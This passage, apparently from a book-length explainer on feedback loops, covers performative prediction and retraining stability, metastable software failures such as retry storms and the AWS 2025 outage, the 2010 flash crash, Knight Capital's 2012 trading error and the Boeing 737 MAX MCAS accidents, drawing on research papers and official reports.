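Because the correction changes only the input, a police force could apply it to a commercial product without seeing the code. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, which treats crimes like earthquakes, with each one making others nearby more likely for a while. They trained it on the previous 180 days of Oakland incidents and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and didn't converge on the right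 value. With it, they stayed around the right value but were still noisy.

All of this assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate. If they record offences more readily in B, the corrected urn reflects this difference in recording. The model also has only two areas, tracks only counts, and leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter crime, sending more officers to B lowers its crime rate, which is opposing feedback.

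Los Angeles, one of PredPol's best-known customers, stopped using it in 2020, and its police chief cited financial constraints. Santa Cruz in California banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and wound down at the end of 2023. None of this tests the urn model, since money and public opposition can end a program whether or not it has created a runaway feedback loop in patrols.

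### Retraining on data the model has influenced

The urn is a special case of a common practice. Companies train a model, use it, and then retrain it on new data that it has influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such retraining settles. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes what it predicts, as a lender's forecast of default can.

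Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining picks the θ that would have made the smallest average error, or *loss*, on the data produced under the previous θ. Whether this settles depends on three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how much the data react. If two models differ by one unit, the resulting distributions differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
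- β, the *smoothness*, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. In a steeply curved bowl, a given push moves the lowest point only a little.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. If ε < γ/β, the limit is below 1, and retraining converges to a single *stable point*, a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

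Their counterexample at the boundary is the linear equation again. Suppose that the model predicts one number θ, the loss is the squared error, and every outcome equals 1 + εθ. For squared error β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1. The best prediction for the latest data is the outcome itself, which gives

θ(*t* + 1) = 1 + ε · θ(*t*).

Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never settle, because no number equals itself plus one. With ε = 1.1 a stable point exists at −10, but retraining from 0 moves the predictions away from it in growing steps.

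Abrupt reactions to predictions cause a different failure. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Something similar can happen when drivers all take a road at once because it was forecast to be clear.

A loop can settle even when it doesn't meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who altered details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. One retraining method they tested takes a single small step per round. It settled for small values of ε, even though none of the values they tried met the theoretical condition for that method.

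Retraining can be less stable when new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model, as in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022). In their example, the outcome equals 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the prediction. Since retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, the gain becomes 2ε, and retraining diverges once ε exceeds one half. A company that tested only the immediate reaction to its model could believe its safety margin was twice as large as it really was. Brown and colleagues also study waiting for people to finish reacting before each retraining, which takes fewer rounds of retraining in some settings but keeps an outdated model in use for longer.

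### A stable point need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues compare the stable point with the *performative optimum*, the model with the smallest loss on the data that its own use produces. In their example, with numbers invented here, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another default on a loan when there is no model. The model predicts a default rate of 50 per cent plus θ percentage points for the first group and 50 per cent minus θ for the second. The bank's treatment of borrowers then raises the first group's actual default rate by 0.3θ and lowers the second's by the same amount.

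| | θ | Real default rate, first group | Real default rate, second group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.143 | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Performative optimum | 0.25 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.2250 |

Neither the stable point nor the optimum is good for the first group. At the stable point the predictions are exactly right, partly because the bank has made more of that group default. At the optimum the predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups, giving 75 per cent for a group that defaults at 67.5 per cent. The average error is still smaller than at the stable point, because pushing the groups further apart makes individual outcomes easier to guess.

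Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data collected there never contradict the model. They also separate *learning*, where a model fits the world as it is, from *steering*, where it changes the world to fit its predictions. The theory guarantees that stable points and optima lie close together when ε is small compared with γ, but closeness in prediction error does not measure what happens to the borrowers. The cancer clinic's retrained model would also be stable, and its predictions would be accurate for patients it had deprived of a useful treatment.

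### When predictions replace the data

A model's outputs can also end up in its training data as if they were observations. Suppose buyers rely on a model's online estimate when they bid for a house. The sale price then partly reflects the estimate, and the next version of the model learns from that price. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, track how the whole distribution of a model's errors changes from one step to the next.

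Their main theorem uses a scaling factor ψ that squeezes or stretches the distribution of errors. If ψ grows without limit, the errors shrink to zero, and if ψ falls to zero, they spread out without limit. If ψ levels off, the distribution stops changing. When the training procedure stays the same, ψ follows an exponential curve *a*ᵗ, just as the distance from *x\** follows *g*ᵗ in the linear equation.

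In one set of experiments, a model repeatedly predicted values for items from a set of 2,000, and its predictions, with noise added, could replace the true values. When every prediction replaced the true value and no noise was added, the errors shrank towards zero. When the noise variance setting was three times the one that matched the model's own error, the errors spread out more widely. When predictions replaced only a tenth of the values, with slightly less noise, the errors stayed almost the same.

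The shrinking errors are the more deceptive result. The model seems to become perfect because it is predicting copies of its own output, and its score no longer depends on what the houses are worth. Veprikov and colleagues call this outcome the positive feedback loop, although it is the influence of the predictions that grows while the error shrinks. They tested only two artificial data sets and three simple linear models, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't show how common either outcome is.

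### When some of the signal comes from outside

The condition ε < γ/β covers models with a fairly weak influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. His answer depends on a *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect. The stable signal corresponds to *b* in the linear equation.

In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Let *f\** be the video's quality, α the strength of its effect on watching time, and *c* the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes β for *c*, but it is unrelated to the smoothness β above.) The platform also adds a penalty δ for large predictions, a technique called *regularisation*. Each retraining gives

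*f*(*t* + 1) = (α*f\** + *c* · *f*(*t*)) / (1 + δ).

The gain is *c*/(1 + δ), so the platform can bring it below 1 with a large enough penalty, however strong the positive feedback. Suppose α = 1, *c* = 3 and δ = 5, which gives a gain of one half. Suppose also that quality alone would keep viewers watching one video for 6 minutes and another for 3, but the first model's estimates of both times are badly wrong.

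| Round | Prediction for the better video (minutes) | Prediction for the worse video (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Long run | 2 | 1 |

By the fourth round the better video ranks first, and in the long run the predictions have the same two-to-one ratio as the videos' quality. But the predicted watch times are wrong. When the prediction is 2 minutes, people watch the better video for 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 minutes. Hardt states that retraining recovers only the direction of the signal, which is enough for ranking but not for forecasting.

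For ranking, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking then approaches the order of quality however strong the positive feedback is, but stronger feedback makes this slower. If feedback accounts for 90 per cent of the combined strength and quality for 10 per cent, the bound on the remaining misalignment shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

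In the urn, by contrast, an area whose discovery rate is one percentage point higher eventually receives every patrol. The results differ because the video platform estimates watching time for each video it shows, while the urn adds up discoveries without dividing by the number of patrols. A police program that recorded discoveries per patrol would find 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, as long as both areas kept receiving patrols. Hardt's proofs similarly assume that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data.

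The reassuring ranking result also requires feedback to be roughly equally strong for every item. Hardt's more general formula lets the strength vary, which can put items in the wrong order. For example, if two videos have quality worth 6 and 5 minutes and feedback strengths of 3 and 4, then with the same penalty their predictions settle at 6/3 = 2 and 5/2 = 2.5, so the worse video ranks first. A stable signal can also be unfair. If officers always record more offences in one area, that habit is as stable as the crime rate.

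Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10 per cent of each round's data is fresh and reliable, and each model fits its data perfectly, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all the old text and add to it each round, with 10 per cent of each addition fresh, then after many rounds, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

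Operators can sometimes measure a loop's gain early. Hardt shows that three successive versions of a model are enough if the conditions stay constant, because the ratio of one change to the previous change equals the gain. In the factory, breakdowns rose from 10 hours to 25 and then to 47.5, so the changes were 15 and 22.5 hours and the gain was 22.5/15, or 1.5. A manager could have identified the runaway in the third month, while output was still on target. If the amount of wear had also changed during those months, the ratio would have included its effect and given the wrong gain.

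## Why can a loop persist after its trigger has gone?

A loop that follows the linear equation has only one level at which it can settle, so if its gain is between 0 and 1, it returns to that level after any shock. Some systems have two such levels. They may run normally for months, until a shock lasting a few minutes leaves them in a bad state for hours after it ends. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. The gain in such a system is below 1 while the system is healthy, so small disturbances die out. A large enough disturbance raises the gain above 1, and the system gets worse until it reaches some limit and stays there.

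The best-known example is the *retry storm*. A client (a program that requests something from a server) waits a fixed time for an answer, then sends the request again. This works well if the first request got lost. But if the server is only slow, the repeated requests add to its work and slow it further, so more requests time out and clients send even more repeats.

### A queue that stays full

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a single server that handles an average of 10 requests a second, with clients normally sending 9.5 new ones. A client waits 9 seconds for an answer before retrying, up to three times. From second 200 to second 400, a burst raises new requests to 20 a second. The rate then returns to 9.5, but the queue still hasn't emptied 600 seconds later.

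Before the burst, the standard queueing formula gives an average of about 19 requests in the system and a wait of about two seconds. During the burst, at least ten more requests arrive each second than the server can handle, so the queue passes 90 in about seven seconds. A request that joins behind 90 others waits about nine seconds, which is the timeout. Clients then start resending requests, but the originals stay in the queue, so the server eventually processes them as well and sends answers after the clients have stopped waiting. An operator who counted only processed requests would see a server working at full capacity.

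The paper's mathematical model shows why this continues after the burst. Its queue holds at most 100 requests, and at most 20 timed-out requests can be waiting for a retry. About three-quarters of those return to the queue every nine seconds, or 15/9 (about 1.7) requests a second.

| Situation | New requests per second | Retries per second, at most | Total, against a capacity of 10 | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
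| Normal load, full queue | 9.5 | 1.7 | 11.2 | Stays full |
| Normal load, full queue, no retries allowed | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Empties |
| Arrivals cut to 8, full queue | 8 | 1.7 | 9.7 | Empties |

Without retries, the server can handle half a request a second more than it receives, so it would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. A queue like this has no metastable state, because it empties whenever requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them and grows whenever they arrive faster. Alvaro and colleagues think this partly explains why queueing theorists had written so little about metastability.

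*Throttling* means limiting the rate at which requests reach a server. When Alvaro and colleagues throttled arrivals to 8 a second after the burst, the simulated server recovered quickly. A smaller cut might not have worked, because at 9 new requests a second the total with a full queue would still be 10.7. By this arithmetic, the limit has to be below about 8.3. The throttle can be lifted once the queue is short, because few requests then time out and the server can handle 9.5 a second again.

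The tipping point is harder to locate. Dividing the work evenly gives 90 requests, or nine seconds of work. Alvaro and colleagues give several figures between about 65 and 100, depending on whether they look at which way the model tends to move or how long it takes to recover. There may be no exact figure, since service times vary and the outcome also depends on how many retries are already waiting.

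Alvaro and colleagues prove that the bad state in their model will eventually end, because at some point enough requests will happen to arrive late or finish early for the queue to empty. But this can take a very long time. They also modelled two servers in a chain, based on an industrial service, where the first received one request every two seconds and the second could handle 2.8 a second. The model's *mixing time*, roughly how long it takes for its starting state to stop mattering, was ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

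Spare capacity doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a simulated server could handle 10 requests a second but normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for a response and retried up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, the server stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the limit was 35. The server can clear 35 requests in about three and a half seconds, before most of them time out. The longer queue turns fewer requests away during the burst, but takes about fifteen seconds to clear, so many clients have given up by the time the server reaches their requests.

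### Evidence from real outages

The term "metastable failure" comes from a paper by Bronson and colleagues that used simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021) quotes its main claim, that the root cause of such a failure is the feedback loop that sustains it, not the event that triggered it. Many triggers can lead to the same bad state, so removing one leaves the system open to the others.

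*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in public incident reports, which numbered more than 600 according to slides by Huang (2022). It added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers, and spikes in load appeared in about 35 per cent of the incidents. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted three days.

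In more than half the cases, engineers reduced the load, for example by throttling or dropping requests. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the researchers treated heavy load reduction as one of the signs of a metastable failure when choosing cases. They also marked several of the 21 cases as only plausible because the reports lacked necessary details. The study shows that these failures happen at many organisations, but not what share of all outages they make up.

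Huang and colleagues also deliberately caused a retry storm in a MongoDB database running on three servers. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers temporarily took processing power away from the main server, then restored it to see whether the database would recover.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
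| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the failed run, clients were soon sending about 20,000 requests a second, but only about 600 succeeded. A shock one second shorter would have prevented this. After the tipping point, restoring the server's full processing power made no difference.

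The study's rule for finding a load that is always safe is to divide the system's normal capacity by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. With three retries, each request can become four, so the server that handles 10 requests a second is certain to recover only if its normal load is below 2.5. Few companies want to leave three-quarters of their equipment idle, but one database cluster in the study ran at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, and it recovered by itself when the trigger ended.

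More often, operators accept the risk because it saves money. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a *cache*, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90 per cent of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database. They time out, and the cache stays empty because it refills only when the database answers in time. The fraud filter that kept blocking a small shop's payments was stuck in the same way.

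The Twitter case shows how hard it can be to judge how much to cut the load. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in a service's memory. The program spent more time on *garbage collection*, which frees memory that it no longer needs, and so had less time for requests. Operators reduced the load in three steps. During the second step, the load was more than 20 per cent lower than shortly before the peak, but the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only when they restarted it.

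### Parts that unsettle each other

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that earlier work focused on overload, a symptom, and so missed the underlying cause and some of the failures. They distinguish a *metastable fault*, a weakness in the design, from the failure it may lead to.

In a system with a metastable fault, each part can recover by itself if its surroundings behave well. But while recovering, each part can disturb the next, and these disturbances form a circle. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give each part a *potential*, a number that is zero when the part is healthy and that only another part or an outside event can raise. A metastable failure occurs if potentials keep rising above zero even though outside conditions have returned to normal. The paper proves that every metastable failure requires a metastable fault, but a system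 with the fault need not fail, depending on the order in which its parts act.

In a retry storm, the server's potential is its excess queue, and the clients' potential is their excess of unanswered requests. Retries lengthen the queue. The server handles requests in order of arrival, so it spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered, which doesn't reduce the number still unanswered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore recommend changing the order of work, either by having the server handle first attempts before retries or by having clients wait longer after each failed attempt (*exponential backoff*). Either change prevents the failure in their model without refusing new requests, although backoff makes some clients wait longer.

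One case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users and involved no queueing delay. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, or *heartbeat*. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep too. Servers took longer to wake than to go to sleep, so by the time the replacements were running, there were too few to share the load, and they also missed heartbeats. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

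Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a modified manager would avoid this by delaying each sleep command by more than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking took 60 seconds and the timeout were 10, the manager would have to wait more than 70 seconds. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, which real servers may not do. It also concerns how a system is designed before it fails. For failures already under way, they note that incident reports repeatedly describe drastic measures, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, as the only ones that worked.

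### The AWS outage of October 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, dealt with both a self-sustaining overload and a safety system that kept removing working equipment. The times below are in Pacific time and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025).

At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, lost its entry in the DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS runs several copies of a program that updates these entries. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated sets, then deleted the one that had just come into use. This left an empty entry that the automation couldn't repair. Engineers found the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25.

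Customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. AWS places new machines only on physical servers that have a *lease*, a temporary registration that a management program must renew every few minutes. Many leases had expired while the program couldn't reach DynamoDB. When the database came back, the program tried to restore them, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for ending it. After trying several other measures, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 and began emptying the queues by restarting selected machines that ran the program. The program had restored every lease by 5:28, three hours after the engineers repaired the original fault.

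The delay left a backlog of network settings, so some new virtual machines started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, use *health checks* to test whether equipment responds, and the system removes equipment from service if it fails. Some working equipment failed these checks because its network settings hadn't arrived yet. It went back into service when it passed a later check, but it might then fail the next one.

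These reversals put more load on the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic *failover*, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres when the group appears to have failed. This took working capacity out of service, and customers' connections failed where the remaining capacity couldn't carry the traffic. The errors began at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which let all the healthy equipment return to service and ended the connection errors.

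The health check problem wasn't strictly a metastable failure, because its trigger was still present. Network settings didn't reach new machines at normal speed until 10:36, an hour after the engineers had stopped the failover. The lease problem did outlast its trigger, as DynamoDB had been working for almost two hours before the engineers found a measure that helped. Both stages support Bronson and colleagues' emphasis on the loop over the trigger. Repairing the database didn't restore the leases, while stopping the failover ended the connection errors before the engineers had cleared the network backlog.

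Both interruptions had drawbacks. Because of the throttling, AWS rejected some requests to start machines even after it had restored the leases, and engineers began to relax the limits only at 11:23 a.m. Automatic failover for the load balancers stayed off until 2:09 p.m., so for four and a half hours AWS would have had to respond to a real failure by hand.

AWS said it would correct the error in its DNS automation before turning it back on. It also announced changes that apply whatever triggers the next outage, including a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover and throttling based on queue length.

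## What happened when automated systems in markets and aircraft repeated a harmful action?

AWS's engineers had hours to work out why a repaired service would not recover, but traders and pilots have sometimes had only minutes. Official investigators have reconstructed three such cases in detail: the sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on 6 May 2010, the 45 minutes of mistaken trading that cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. Only in the 2010 case did the system's own actions lead it to act on a larger scale, though all three look like runaway feedback from outside. People still dispute how much that escalation mattered in 2010.

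### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By early afternoon on 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were down more than 4 per cent. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US regulators of futures markets (CFTC) and share markets (SEC).

The steep fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a further fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

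Tying sales to volume normally limits their effect on the price. Offering thousands of contracts in a quiet market pushes the price down, while the same offer in a busy market may have little effect. The program met its target as long as its share of trading stayed near 9 per cent. But the target used volume as a proxy for the number of people willing to buy and keep the contracts, and that afternoon volume was a poor guide to that number.

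High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They soon began to resell, often to each other. According to the CFTC and SEC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. All of those trades counted towards the volume that set the program's pace.

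Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If reselling doubles the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived. If each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, the program then sells about 0.09 × *k* more, and this number is the loop gain. It is above 1 only if *k* is more than about 11, meaning that each contract has to change hands about 11 times in a minute. That would be a lot on an ordinary day. High-frequency traders were passing contracts around fast enough to make it conceivable for a few seconds, but the figures in the joint report aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

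The falling price created a second loop. As the E-Mini fell, firms that had bought on the way down sold to limit their losses, and many would-be buyers withdrew. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. With so few buyers left, each sale pushed the price down further. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent.

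An automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, then stopped trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), the Institute for Financial Markets, explains that this safeguard exists because many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, setting off a chain of sales. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. CME said the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders, according to part of its response to the joint report reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

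The pause was automatic, and it did not stop the selling program, which continued until about 2:51. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about five and a half minutes afterwards, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. The program's pace alone therefore can't explain the fall. Fast selling did great damage when buyers were scarce but little after they returned, and the program did not measure how scarce buyers were.

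CME's pause also covered only its own market. In the share markets, the fall had tripped internal limits in many firms' automated systems, which had then stopped quoting reasonable prices. Over the next 15 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and US markets have since introduced pauses for individual shares.

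### Who or what caused the flash crash?

The joint report began its account with the large sale on 6 May, which took about 20 minutes. The same investor had sold 75,000 contracts in a single program once before, but that sale took more than five hours and combined manual trading with algorithms that took into account price and time as well as volume.

CME objected to this emphasis, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was running. It added that the market had been falling well before the sale began, and that more than half of the contracts were sold as prices rose. These figures are hard to dispute, and they count against any account in which one seller overwhelmed the market by volume alone. They matter less to an account based on feedback, because a loop can amplify a small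 disturbance. CME also had an interest in the question, since the trouble began in its own market.

The economist Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors used the exchange's records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These firms had traded in the same way on the three days before it, with small holdings and high volume. Many people had blamed them. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko and his co-authors, cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's swings. The trading records are good evidence that these firms did not start the fall, but they do not show that the firms had no part in it. Behaviour that is harmless on most days can still carry a disturbance round a loop, and the two booksellers'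 programs also behaved the same way every day.

A criminal case later raised another possible cause of the crash. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Mini contracts from west London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his program had maintained sell orders worth close to $200 million for more than two hours. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home confinement. His plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not that they caused the crash. He had cancelled them about five minutes before the market reached its low, so they could at most have weakened the market beforehand.

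These explanations are compatible, since a nervous market, false sell orders and a very large sale could all have helped to start the fall. They do not establish how much of the later decline came from the volume rule and how much from the withdrawal of buyers. When the price turned after the pause, the large seller was still active and trading faster than before, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered more.

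### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its mistake involved no clever strategy and hardly any feedback. The details come from the settlement order issued by the regulator, the SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

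Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to exchanges. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares, the *parent* order, SMARS might send ten *child* orders for 100 shares each. SMARS had to count the shares bought through the child orders and stop sending more when the parent order was complete.

The failure took nine years to prepare:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
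2. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted completed shares to an earlier place in the program. Power Peg could no longer tell when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested it again, since nobody was using it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
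4. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages. One of them missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders and received the shares but didn't record them, so it kept sending more. In the example above, it would have bought the first 1,000 shares and then kept buying as if it had bought none.

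So Power Peg's measurement for each parent order was stuck at "not yet complete", and sending another child order was the right response to that reading. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. The irrigation controller with the broken moisture sensor failed in the same way.

SMARS made over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

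Knight's trading was large enough to affect prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. But a higher price did not make Power Peg buy more, so the error repeated without amplifying itself.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an internal account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but had not linked it to the program that sent the orders or displayed it on the monitoring screen. At such high volumes, the screen also ran late and gave wrong figures. Because the account collected trades from several sources,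 staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

### Why Knight's first remedy made it worse

The trouble had started on the first day of the new code, so the technology staff had good reason to suspect it. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a fault and often works.

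When Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers, the flag lost its new meaning. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set. The SEC found that more parent orders then triggered Power Peg, as they had on the eighth server. The system stayed connected to the market while staff diagnosed the fault, so the unwanted trades continued. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

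The staff's attempted remedy sped up the losses. Power Peg could not spread to another server by itself. If the staff had done nothing, the eighth server would have continued at the pace set by its own incoming orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). The settlement order also describes a smaller accident at Knight in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by changing that particular system, but did not consider how to stop bad orders from other sources. As with the metastable failures at Facebook, removing one trigger left the firm vulnerable to others.

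### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the third case, too, the measurement could not show that the action had worked, but this time two pilots were working against the software. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling when a pilot flies by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the nose high. MCAS relied on a reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the reading was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

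Each aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on either side, but MCAS used the reading from only one. On both flights that crashed, that sensor wrongly indicated an imminent stall when the aircraft was not close to one. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, which would have been reasonable if the reading had been correct.

Pilots can also move the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel. Doing so interrupted MCAS, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The recorded times from the first crash follow this pattern closely. The captain finished one correction at about 23:25:55, and the next push began at 23:26:00. He finished another at 23:26:12, and the next push began at 23:26:17.

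### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, 2019) found that the replacement read 21 degrees too high and that the installation test had not revealed this. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped this by using two cutout switches to turn off electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. They reported some of the faults, but not that they had needed the switches.

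The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610, with a different crew. The first automatic nose-down push with the flaps retracted came at 23:22:33 UTC and lasted about ten seconds. The crew then extended the flaps, which disables MCAS, and retracted them again about two and a half minutes later. KNKT explicitly attributes 25 activations to MCAS between 23:25:27 and the end of the recording at 23:31:54. The total is 27 with the push at 23:22:33 and a similar one at 23:31:00, which the flight history describes only as automatic nose-down trim.

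For more than five minutes, the captain countered the software's repeated nose-down commands. The recorded stabiliser setting stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where lower settings push the nose further down. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for and read a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answered air traffic control. At 23:30:48 the captain asked him to take over the controls.

| Time (UTC) | What moved the stabiliser | Duration | Setting afterwards |
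|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down push | 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, then first officer for 1 second | 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose up | 4 seconds | 3.4 |
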